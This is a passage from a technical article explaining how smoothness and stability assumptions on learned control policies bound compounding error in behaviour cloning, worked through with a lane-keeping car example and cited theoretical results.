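# Smoothness assumptions on learned policies and how they bound the spread of errors across states

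## What a smooth policy is and how one error leads to the next

Imitation learning builds a controller for a machine, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car, from recordings of an expert doing the task. The recordings pair each situation with the expert's action, and a learning algorithm fits a function to those pairs. When the function runs the machine, its small mistakes carry the machine into situations slightly different from the recorded ones. Engineers and theorists often argue that if similar situations get similar actions, a property called smoothness, then a function that is accurate on the recordings should stay roughly accurate near them. This argument is sound within limits, which depend on what exactly is smooth and on how a small error changes the machine's position a moment later.

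### One car, two imitators

Take a car on a straight road. Its *state* $x_t$ is its distance in metres from the centre of the lane at step $t$, and the *action* $u_t$ is the sideways correction over the next step. The *dynamics* $f$ turn the present state and action into the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) = x_t + u_t.$$

(A real car also has a heading and a speed, so its state would be a list of numbers. The arguments below work the same way for lists, with distance in place of absolute difference.)

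A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. Policies that give distributions need their own definitions of continuity. The *expert* $\pi^*$ is the policy that produced the demonstrations. Here it is $\pi^*(x) = -0.5x$, so the driver removes half of the offset at every step. The *imitator* $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, $\hat\pi$ is learned by ordinary supervised learning on the expert's recorded states and actions, with no further access to the driver or the car.

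There are two ways to score $\hat\pi$, and the whole subject lives in the gap between them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, set them out for a run of $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*. The *expert-distribution error* compares actions on states that the expert visits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\|, \qquad x_t \text{ from the expert's own runs.}$$

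The *execution error* is how much worse the imitator does than the expert, or how far it strays from the expert's path, when it runs by itself. *Compounding error* is the growth in the ratio of execution error to expert-distribution error as $H$ increases. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, call compounding error exponential when this ratio grows at least as fast as $c^H$ for some $c > 1$.

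Now suppose that every demonstration starts in the centre of the lane. The expert stays there, and every recorded pair is "offset 0, correction 0". Consider two imitators that behaviour cloning might produce from such data:

$$\hat\pi_A(x) = 0.01 - 0.5x, \qquad \hat\pi_B(x) = 0.01 + 0.5x.$$

Policies $\hat\pi_A$ and $\hat\pi_B$ are both wrong by one centimetre at the only state in the data, and both change their action by half a metre per metre of offset. Under $\hat\pi_A$, the car settles two centimetres off centre. Under $\hat\pi_B$, it is one centimetre off after the first step, two and a half after the second, and 1.13 metres after the tenth. Neither the recordings nor any measure of how steep the policies are gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

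### What "smooth" means

The usual formal condition is Lipschitz continuity. A policy is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|\pi(x) - \pi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all states } x, x',$$

and its *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. The picture is a graph that is nowhere steeper than slope $L$. The expert and both imitators above have $L = 0.5$. The definition keeps the size of the slope and throws away its sign, which is why it cannot separate steering back from steering away.

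That version is global because a single constant applies to all pairs of states. A policy is *locally* Lipschitz if each state has a neighbourhood $U$ on which the policy is Lipschitz, with a constant $L(U)$ specific to that neighbourhood. For example, a driver who corrects gently in the middle of the lane and sharply beside a kerb has a large global constant, but a smaller local constant in the middle of the lane. Kwak and Hwang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that no single constant fits all regions well, so imposing one on a policy can rule out the best policy.

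A second condition limits bending instead of steepness. A policy is *$M$-smooth* if it is twice continuously differentiable and its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. It follows that the tangent at a state $x$ predicts nearby actions with an error that shrinks quadratically:

$$\|\pi(x') - \pi(x) - \nabla\pi(x)(x' - x)\| \le \tfrac{M}{2}\,\|x' - x\|^2.$$

The constant $M$ limits how quickly the policy's slope can change. A straight-line policy has $M = 0$ however steep it is. A policy with kinks, such as those in ReLU networks, can have a modest $L$ but no finite $M$.

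Stability is a property of the system, or of the system together with a policy. A machine runs in *open loop* when its actions are fixed in advance and in *closed loop* when a policy picks each action from the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong notion, exponential incremental input-to-state stability, with constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$. It requires that any two runs, with different starts and different inputs, satisfy

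$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

In a closed loop, $u_k$ is a disturbance added to the policy's action. If the system is stable in this sense, the effect of a disturbance dies away, like the effect of a push on a marble in a bowl. The constant $C$ allows the effect to grow for a while first, so a stable system can still widen some gaps between states in a single step.

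The car in open loop fails the test because an uncorrected offset never shrinks. When the expert steers, the car passes with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. When $\hat\pi_B$ steers, the gap between two cars grows by half at every step, so no values of $C$ and $\rho$ satisfy the test.

### Smooth in the state, in the parameters or over time

Papers use the word "smooth" for at least two further properties, and neither can stand in for smoothness in the state.

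One kind of smoothness is in the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A small change to the parameters then makes only a small change to the action at a fixed state. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, note that a 2015 bound by Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, otherwise similar to their own, assumes this kind of smoothness. It implies little about how the action changes between neighbouring states. For example, with the policy $\pi_\theta(x) = \theta\sin(1000x)$, changing $\theta$ by 0.01 never changes the action by more than 0.01. But at $\theta = 1$ the slope in $x$ reaches 1000, so if $x$ is in metres, a shift of about three millimetres can move the action from one extreme to the other.

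The other is smooth motion over time, meaning that successive actions lie close together. Kwak and Hwang call this temporal smoothness, as against the spatial smoothness of similar actions in similar states. It has a practical motive: rapid oscillation in the commands wears out hardware and can be dangerous. A formula that Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, build on shows how the two are related. By the chain rule,

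$$\dot u = \nabla\pi(x)\,\dot x,$$

so the rate at which the action changes is the policy's slope times the velocity of the state. A small $L$ therefore does give calm actions, provided that the state moves slowly. The converse fails, because $\dot x$ picks out only the slope in the direction of travel. A car that runs down the middle of the lane produces a perfectly steady stream of corrections under $\pi^*$, and this stream carries no information about the slope sideways. Compounding error is mostly about sideways, that is, about states just off the expert's path.

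### How far a demonstration reaches

With smoothness in the state pinned down, the intuitive argument from the opening becomes a short proof. Let $x$ be a new state and $x_i$ the nearest demonstrated one. Going from $\hat\pi(x)$ to $\pi^*(x)$ by way of the two actions at $x_i$ gives

$$\|\hat\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)\| \le \|\hat\pi(x) - \hat\pi(x_i)\| + \|\hat\pi(x_i) - \pi^*(x_i)\| + \|\pi^*(x_i) - \pi^*(x)\|,$$

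and the Lipschitz condition takes care of the two outer terms:

$$\|\hat\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)\| \le \underbrace{\|\hat\pi(x_i) - \pi^*(x_i)\|}_{\text{error at the demonstration}} + (L_{\hat\pi} + L_{\pi^*})\,\|x - x_i\|.$$

The expert has to be smooth too, because a smooth imitator can still make a large error at $x$ if the expert's action jumps between $x_i$ and $x$. In the car example the two constants add up to 1, so the permitted action error rises from 0.01 at the nearest demonstration to 0.11 ten centimetres away.

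Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, extend this to whole regions. They train a policy with a cap on its Lipschitz constant. If every point in a region is within $\delta$ of a recorded state, the action error anywhere in the region is at most the training error plus $\delta$ times the sum of the cap and the expert's Lipschitz constant. When the demonstrations start from random points, the probability that the error exceeds this bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

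Raising the cap lets the policy fit the data better but loosens the guarantee between demonstrated states. Setting it below the expert's constant makes an exact copy impossible. In the paper's two simulations, the expert's constant was 0.51 for a vehicle that tracks a reference path and 16.65 for a wheeled robot. With caps of 1 and 50 the learned policies matched the experts exactly, and with caps of 0.1 and 0.5 they did not. The experts' constants also affect how close the demonstrations must be. To hold the distance term to 0.1, the vehicle needs a demonstration within about 0.066 of every state, and the robot needs one within 0.0015 (each in its own units).

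That may be feasible for a state with one or two components. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and the demonstrations sit on a grid with ten points per axis. One component takes ten points, and ten components take $10^{10}$. The point farthest from the grid is also farther away in ten dimensions, at $0.05\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$ compared with 0.05 in one, because the small gaps along every axis add up. Cheng and colleagues test on control tasks whose states have between 28 and 83 components. The same grid would need at least $10^{28}$ points there, whereas a typical full dataset in D4RL, another benchmark they use, holds about a million recorded steps.

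Covering the whole state space is unnecessary. A competent driver never visits most of the states a car could be in, and the imitator only has to be accurate in the states it visits, but its own earlier errors affect which states those are.

### From one step to the next

Let $d_t = \|\hat x_t - x^*_t\|$ be the distance between the imitator's run and the expert's run from the same start. Suppose the dynamics are Lipschitz as well, with constant $L_x$ in the state and $L_u$ in the action:

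$$\|f(x,u) - f(x',u')\| \le L_x\|x - x'\| + L_u\|u - u'\|.$$

After one more step the two runs differ for two reasons. They started the step in different places, and the imitator would have chosen a slightly wrong action even in the expert's place. To separate the two, insert the point $f(x^*_t, \hat\pi(x^*_t))$, which is where the car would land if the imitator acted from the expert's state. The distance from $\hat x_{t+1}$ to that point is at most $(L_x + L_u L)\,d_t$, where $L$ is the imitator's Lipschitz constant: the gap passes through the dynamics once directly and once by way of the changed action. The distance from that point to $x^*_{t+1}$ is at most $L_u\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest action error on the expert's states. Together,

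$$d_{t+1} \le (L_x + L_u L)\,d_t + L_u\varepsilon.$$

Write $a = L_x + L_u L$ for the multiplier. Starting from $d_0 = 0$ and applying the inequality over and over gives a geometric sum,

$$d_t \le L_u\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1}) = L_u\varepsilon\,\frac{a^t - 1}{a - 1} \quad (a \ne 1),$$

and simply $t L_u\varepsilon$ when $a = 1$. The recursion is not peculiar to policies. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves the same inequality by induction for learned models that predict a system's next state, with the same split into exponential growth, linear growth and levelling off.

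For the car, $L_x = L_u = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, so the multiplier is 1.5. With an action error of 0.01 the bound permits the following deviations, in metres:

| Steps | Multiplier 0.9 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 66.5 |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the deviation would never exceed 0.1, however long the run, but with a multiplier of 1.5, the permitted deviation is greater than the width of the road by step 20.

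The bound is very loose for $\hat\pi_A$, whose true deviation never exceeds 0.02, but exact at every step for $\hat\pi_B$. Since the two policies share every constant in the formula, those constants alone cannot give a tighter bound. A Lipschitz condition limits the factor by which a gap can grow in one step. When that limit is above 1, the gap can still grow exponentially over many steps.

Al Makdah and colleagues split the step the other way round. Their multiplier is the Lipschitz constant of the expert's closed loop, treated as a single map. For the car it is 0.5, because the correction partly cancels the offset before absolute values are taken. However, $\varepsilon$ must now bound the action error at the imitator's own states, which requires something like the nearest-demonstration bound. By that measure $\hat\pi_B$ is a poor imitator, since its action error at offset $x$ is $0.01 +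 x$, which grows with the drift.

Continuous time makes the loss of sign more visible. Cheng and colleagues derive

$$\|\hat x(t) - x^*(t)\| \le \frac{L_u}{\beta}\left(e^{\beta t} - 1\right)\max_{\tau\le t}\|\hat\pi(x^*(\tau)) - \pi^*(x^*(\tau))\|,$$

with $\beta = L_x + L_u L_{\pi^*} + L_u L_e$, where $L_e$ limits the slope of the difference between the two policies and $L_x$ and $L_u$ now describe the velocity of the state. Every term in $\beta$ is zero or positive. So there is no counterpart to the column for 0.9, and the bound never levels off, even for a system that returns to rest by itself.

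### Can the multiplier be below 1?

Many theoretical results assume that the multiplier is below 1, at least after discounting. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A standard condition for well-behaved results is $\gamma L_p(1 + L) < 1$, where $L_p$ is a single Lipschitz constant for the dynamics in state and action together. The left side is $\gamma$ times the multiplier when $L_x = L_u = L_p$. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) still assumes this condition in a bound for policies that run inside learned models.

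Maran and colleagues call the condition very demanding and often unrealistic, and their reasons are convincing. It could hold because $\gamma$ is small, but practitioners set $\gamma$ close to 1. The car would need $\gamma$ below two thirds, which amounts to a horizon of about three steps. It could hold because $L_p$ is below 1, but then any two states would converge whenever the same actions were applied to both. Or $L$ could be close to zero, but then the action hardly depends on the state and the policy has almost no control over the system. *Beyond Myopic World Models*, a 2026 paper on predicting far ahead, similarly describes a state constant above 1 as "the norm rather than the exception" for chaotic systems and for robots that push and grip things.

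Even $L = 0$ does not stop nearby states from moving apart. Maran and colleagues give an example with only one available action, so the policy is as smooth as possible. The state lies between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by 1.15 until it reaches either end of that range. Two starting states close to zero are four times as far apart after ten steps. The total discounted reward, as a function of the starting state, has a slope of about 7.27 at zero when $\gamma = 0.75$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the product $0.9 \times 1.15$ exceeds 1 and the slope becomes infinite. All of this amplification comes from the dynamics, so smoothing the policy cannot remove it.

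What does prevent compounding is stability of the loop that the imitator itself closes. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if $f$ together with $\hat\pi$ is incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and each step's cost is 1-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L)\times\text{expert-distribution error}.$$

The factor no longer depends on the horizon. It still includes the smoothness constant, but that constant now multiplies the error only once, whereas in the recursion it was part of a quantity raised to the power $t$. For $\hat\pi_A$ the factor is 5 for a run of any length.

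But this stability depends on $f$ and $\hat\pi$ together, and the learner does not know $f$. Zhang and colleagues observe that an imitator can destabilise a system even when the expert keeps it stable, as $\hat\pi_B$ does to the car.

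## Discrete and continuous actions: when a smoothness assumption becomes necessary

Suppose the driver has only three buttons, for left, straight and right. The imitator presses either the expert's button or a different one, so there are no small action errors. The oldest guarantees for behaviour cloning count these mistakes without using any distance between states or between actions.

### Counting mistakes

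Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the standard bound. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the imitator picks a wrong action at step $t$ of the expert's own runs, with average $\epsilon$ over the $H$ steps. Start the expert and the imitator in the same state, with the same luck in any random part of the dynamics. Until the imitator's first mistake the two runs are identical, so the imitator is still on the expert's states, and the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, assume the worst, which is full cost at every remaining step. At most $H$ steps remain, so

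$$\text{execution error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t \cdot H = H^2\epsilon.$$

The expected number of mistakes on the expert's runs is $H\epsilon$, so the ratio between the two errors is at most $H$, which is 20 for 20 steps. With a multiplier of 1.5, the bound for continuous actions allowed the car's deviation to reach 6,650 times the action error over the same 20 steps.

Quadratic growth does occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which the learner trains on correct previous outputs but at test time receives its own. The expected number of mistakes is

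$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12.$$

One can get this number from a sequence with two possible outputs at each step, where each slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average when given correct inputs and about 4.7 when given its own outputs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) discusses this mismatch between training and use under the name covariate shift.

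The worst case assumes that a mistake ruins the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues derive a smaller bound for cases where the expert could recover from the mistake. Suppose one wrong action adds at most $c$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and the imitator's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself. Then the extra cost is at most $cH\epsilon$. With $H = 200$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 3$, this is 0.6, compared with 40 from the quadratic bound. If a mistake is irreparable, $c$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

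That bound requires a low error rate on the states the imitator visits, which the recordings do not cover. The paper's remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that runs the imitator, asks the expert for the right action at each state it reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains again. DAgger is therefore not behaviour cloning, which trains only on the recordings.

### Scoring whole runs

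In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra found that behaviour cloning can do better on long runs without any interaction. They measured the error over a whole run instead of step by step.

The simplest case has deterministic policies and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates that includes the expert. The learner has $n$ recorded runs and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. For each candidate, let $q$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert somewhere on a fresh expert run. A candidate with $q > \eta$ survives all $n$ recordings with probability at most $(1-\eta)^n \le e^{-\eta n}$, so the probability that any such candidate survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\eta n}$. Setting this equal to a small $\delta$ and solving for $\eta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's choice satisfies

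$$q \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The imitator matches the expert exactly on a fraction $1-q$ of runs and loses at most $H$ on the rest. The execution error is therefore at most $H\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which is linear in $H$.

Take a thousand candidates, a thousand recorded runs and $\delta = 0.01$. Then $q$ is at most 0.0115. The error rate per step cannot exceed $q$, but it could be as large, and for $H = 200$ the quadratic bound would then permit an execution error of 460, more than the total cost of any run. The whole-run argument gives 2.3. If the only cost is a single charge of 1 for failing the task, it gives 0.0115 and the horizon drops out altogether. (This relies on a single policy serving all steps. With a separate rule for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows in proportion to $H$.)

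For policies that output probabilities, agreement is a matter of degree, and this is where the *log-loss* comes in. It charges the imitator $-\log$ of the probability that it gave to the expert's action. Probabilities multiply along a run, so the sum of these charges is $-\log$ of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Minimising the log-loss therefore amounts to choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. In place of $q$ the analysis uses the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions over runs,

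$$d_{\mathrm{Hel}}^2(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_\omega \left(\sqrt{P(\omega)} - \sqrt{Q(\omega)}\right)^2,$$

where $\omega$ ranges over possible runs. Simchowitz and colleagues summarise the outcome by noting that, with the log-loss, a longer horizon may do no harm to performance.

Both kinds of bound rely on the fact that, when the set of actions is finite, a learner with enough data will pick exactly the expert's action most of the time.

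### A continuous action is never exactly right

That fact no longer holds when the action is a real number. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a very easy learning problem, in which the unknown policy is a 1-Lipschitz function on the interval from 0 to 1 and the learner sees its exact value at $n$ random points. Copying the value at the nearest sample typically gives an error of order $1/n$ at most, because the nearest sample is typically about that far away and the function cannot change by more than the distance. Yet for any learning algorithm, there are functions for which the expected rate of exact agreement is zero.

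Their proof draws the function at random:

$$g(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\cos(2\pi i z), \qquad D > n,$$

with each $w_i$ uniform between $-16^{-i}$ and $16^{-i}$. The $n$ samples give $n$ linear equations for $D$ unknown weights, so at least one combination of weights stays free. Its possible values form a continuum, and so do the possible values of $g$ at almost every other point. Any single guess is then exactly right with probability zero.

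The same thing happens with two weights and one sample. A sample at $z = 0$ gives $w_1 + w_2$, but at $z = 0.25$ the function equals $-w_2$, which the sum does not determine. A guess of 0 has an error of at most $1/256$, or about 0.004, but is almost never exactly correct.

This excellent imitator errs at every step by the mistake count, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound $H^2\epsilon$ exceeds the largest possible cost. The log-loss analysis is no more useful. When the expert is deterministic and the imitator gives the expert's action probability $p$, the squared Hellinger distance at that step is $1-\sqrt p$, which is 1 here because $p = 0$. The *total variation* distance, which is the smallest probability of disagreement achievable by drawing from two distributions jointly, is also 1, its maximum. Maran and colleagues give an example of an imitator with a small squared error and a total variation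 distance of 1.

Rounding every action to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can then compound exponentially. A guarantee for continuous actions therefore has to depend on how close actions are rather than on whether they match exactly, which requires assuming that close actions have similar consequences.

### Making the consequences smooth

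The imitator's *Q-function*, $Q_h(x,u)$, is the expected cost from step $h$ to the end of the run if the imitator takes action $u$ in state $x$ at that step and follows $\hat\pi$ afterwards.

To see how it enters, imagine a series of mixed runs. In run number $h$ the expert drives for the first $h$ steps and the imitator drives the rest. Run 0 is all imitator and run $H$ is all expert, so the execution error is the sum of the cost differences between neighbours in the series. Runs $h-1$ and $h$ coincide until step $h$, where both are in a state $x^*_h$ from the expert's own path. There one takes the imitator's action and the other the expert's, and afterwards the imitator drives both. The difference in expected cost is exactly a difference in $Q_h$:

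$$\text{execution error} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[Q_h(x^*_h, \hat\pi(x^*_h)) - Q_h(x^*_h, \pi^*(x^*_h))\right].$$

Reinforcement learning researchers know this identity as the performance difference lemma. If $Q_h$ always lies between 0 and $B$, each term is at most $B$ times the probability of a mistake, which returns the quadratic bound when $B = H$. If instead $Q_h$ is $L_Q$-Lipschitz in the action, each term is at most $L_Q$ times the distance between the two actions, and

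$$\text{execution error} \le L_Q \times \text{expert-distribution error}.$$

This formula uses only the expert's states, so the recordings cover them. It accounts for what happens at the imitator's own states only through $L_Q$.

In the continuous-action car example, the two imitators share every policy constant but differ in $L_Q$. Let the cost of a step be the offset in metres, capped at 1, and suppose the steering changes by a small amount $d$ at one step. Under $\hat\pi_A$, the offset changes by $d$, then $d/2$, then $d/4$, and so on, so the total cost changes by at most $2d$. Under $\hat\pi_B$, the offset changes by $d$, then $1.5d$, then $2.25d$, and so on, so the total cost changes by about $113d$ after ten steps if the offset stays below the cap.

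The smoothness assumption that replaces exact matching applies to the future cost, which depends on the dynamics as well as the policy. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) likewise shows that errors can compound exponentially even when the expert and the imitator are both Lipschitz.

Maran and colleagues prove a version of the Lipschitz bound that also covers random policies, for costs discounted by $\gamma$. They measure the gap between two action distributions by the *Wasserstein distance* $W$, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic policies it is just the distance between their actions. Their bound is

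$$\text{execution error} \le \frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[W(\hat\pi(\cdot|x), \pi^*(\cdot|x))\right],$$

with $x$ from the expert's runs, weighted by the discount. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, takes the place of the horizon.

### When the future is smooth enough

How could anyone know that $L_Q$ is finite, let alone small? The classical answer comes from Rachelson and Lagoudakis. Suppose the cost is 1-Lipschitz, the dynamics are $L_p$-Lipschitz in state and action together, and the policy is $L$-Lipschitz. Shift the present state and action by a total distance $d$. The immediate cost changes by at most $d$. The next state moves by at most $L_p d$ and the next action by at most $L$ times that, so the next pair shifts by at most $L_p(1+L)d$. Repeating the step and discounting gives

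$$L_Q \le 1 + \gamma L_p(1+L) + \left(\gamma L_p(1+L)\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L)},$$

provided that $\gamma L_p(1+L) < 1$.

The condition from the previous section applies here too, and even modest values violate it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_p = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the product is 1.485, so the series diverges. Its first 20 terms add up to about 5,600. The discount barely helps, because it removes one per cent per step while the smoothness constants allow growth of 50 per cent.

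The condition is sufficient but not necessary: the car under $\hat\pi_A$ has these constants and violates it, although $L_Q$ is at most 2 there.

Maran and colleagues respond with a weaker condition, Hölder continuity. A function is *Hölder continuous* with exponent $\alpha \le 1$ if shifting its input by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most a constant times $d^\alpha$. An exponent of 1 gives Lipschitz continuity. A smaller exponent allows the slope to be infinite at a point, as the square root's is at zero. They prove that when the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz, the value function is always Hölder continuous for some exponent, so there is always some guarantee.

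The reason is that costs are bounded. Write $a = L_p(1+L)$ and suppose $a > 1$. After $k$ steps the shift has grown to at most $a^k d$, but a cost between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. Since $\min(1, y) \le y^\alpha$ for every $y \ge 0$,

$$|Q(x,u) - Q(x,u')| \le \sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k \min(1, a^k d) \le d^\alpha\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma a^\alpha)^k, \qquad d = \|u-u'\|.$$

The last sum is finite whenever $\gamma a^\alpha < 1$, that is, whenever $\alpha < \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln a$.

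This exponent describes how total reward actually varies with the starting state in the one-action example of the previous section, where each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches the end of its range. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives a limit of about 0.75. A state that starts at distance $x$ from zero takes $\ln(1/x)/\ln 1.15$ steps to reach the end, and the discount over that many steps is $x^{0.75}$. Halving the initial offset therefore reduces its effect on total reward by only about 40 per cent.

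For long horizons the exponent becomes tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $a = 1.5$, it must stay below 0.025. Cutting the action error by a factor of a million then lowers the bound by less than a third, and halving the bound requires cutting the error by a factor of about a trillion. With the constant in front included, the calculation above gives a bound below the maximum possible total cost only if the action error is smaller than $10^{-130}$. The Hölder result shows that the execution error vanishes as the action error goes to zero, but with these constants the bound is too loose to serve as a safety margin for an actual robot.

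### Adding noise to the actions

Maran and colleagues also study *noise injection*, a common practice in which the environment executes a randomly perturbed version of the chosen action. The noise makes counting mistakes useful again, because bell curves centred on two different real-valued actions overlap even though the actions themselves don't match.

Suppose both policies add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their actions. If the intended actions differ by $\Delta$, the total variation distance between the noisy ones is at most $\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,\Delta/\sigma$. We can therefore draw the two noisy actions jointly so that they differ with at most that probability. The first-mistake argument then applies with $\epsilon = 0.4\,\Delta/\sigma$ and needs no Lipschitz condition on the dynamics. For the car with $\sigma = 0.1$ metres, $\Delta = 0.001$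 metres and $H = 20$, the execution error is at most 1.6 out of a possible 20, whether the imitator's slope points towards the centre of the lane or away from it.

This guarantee compares the noisy imitator with the noisy expert on states that the noisy expert visits, so the demonstrations must also contain the noise. Maran and colleagues describe the drawback as a bias, because the noisy expert may drive worse than the original. On the straight road, where the expert corrects half the offset at each step, noise of 0.1 metres produces a lasting sway of about 0.115 metres around the centre. Reducing $\sigma$ shrinks the sway and loosens the bound in the same proportion.

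### A stable loop makes the future smooth

The classical condition fails so easily because it adds up sizes and ignores cancellation. The way around this is to make the assumption about the closed loop as a whole. Simchowitz and colleagues do so in the lemma behind the horizon-free bound of the previous section. If $f$ with $\hat\pi$ is incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, a nudge of size $d$ to one action shifts the later states by at most $Cd$, $C\rho d$, $C\rho^2 d$ and so on, which sums to at most $Cd/(1-\rho)$. Each shifted state also shifts the action taken there, by up to $L$ times as much, and the nudged action has a direct cost of its own. Altogether

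$$L_Q \le 1 + (1+L)\frac{C}{1-\rho} \le \frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}.$$

For $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the factor is 30. An imitator that is off by 0.001 at each of 100 steps has an expert-distribution error of 0.1, so its execution error is at most 3 out of a possible 100. The system $f(x,u) = 1.9x + u$ with $\hat\pi(x) = -x$ has these constants. Its state would nearly double at every step without control, but the policy makes it shrink by a tenth instead. The classical product for this system at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.99 \times 1.9 \times 2 \approx 3.8$, far above 1, because the calculation adds the correction to the 1.9, while the system subtracts it.

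Whether $\hat\pi$ achieves this cancellation depends on $f$, which behaviour cloning never learns away from the expert's path. The recordings in which the car stays in the centre of the lane and the driver makes no correction fit both a car with $f(x,u) = x + u$ and one with much more sensitive steering, $f(x,u) = x + 5u$. An imitator with slope $-0.5$ halves the first car's offset at every step. It overcorrects the second car, whose offset changes sign and grows by half at every step. Since the data are identical for both cars, we cannot determine from them which constants $C$ and $\rho$ apply, or whether any do. A test drive would show the difference within a few steps, but behaviour cloning does not include one.

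Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics $f$ could avoid compounding error by searching only among policies that stabilise them, though this might take a lot of computation. In their main counterexample, ambiguity about $f$ causes every learner that returns a smooth deterministic policy to suffer compounding error.

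## A stabilising expert: matching actions, then matching derivatives

Behaviour cloning cannot check that the imitator stabilises the car, but we can often reasonably assume that the expert does, because we would rarely choose to learn from a driver who could not recover from a small bump. We therefore assume that $f$ together with $\pi^*$ is incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, but make no stability assumption about $\hat\pi$.

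### The imitator as a disturbed expert

Write $\Delta(x) = \hat\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)$ for the difference between the two policies at state $x$. Since $\hat\pi = \pi^* + \Delta$, the imitator's run satisfies

$$\hat x_{t+1} = f\big(\hat x_t,\ \pi^*(\hat x_t) + \Delta(\hat x_t)\big).$$

This is the expert's closed loop with a disturbance, as if the expert drove the whole way while a passenger nudged the wheel by $\Delta(\hat x_t)$ at step $t$. Both Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, and Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, build on this rewriting. The expert's stability now limits the imitator's deviation. If both runs start in the same state,

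$$d_{t+1} \le \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|\Delta(\hat x_k)\| \le G \max_{k\le t}\|\Delta(\hat x_k)\|, \qquad G = \frac{C}{1-\rho}.$$

$G$ is the *gain* of the expert's loop. Nudges of size $s$, repeated forever, move the run by at most $Gs$. The gain is 2 on the straight road, and 10 when $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

Here $\Delta$ is evaluated at the imitator's own states, but the recordings only measure it on the expert's path. In the straight-road example, $\hat\pi_A$ has $\Delta(x) = 0.01$ everywhere, so the deviation is at most $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$, which is its true limit. For $\hat\pi_B$, $\Delta(x) = 0.01 + x$, so the difference grows as the car moves off centre and pushes it further away.

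Whether the imitator stays near the expert's path therefore depends on how fast $\Delta$ grows with distance from that path. Pfrommer and colleagues show that if $\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon/G$ everywhere inside a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the path, the imitator never leaves the tube.

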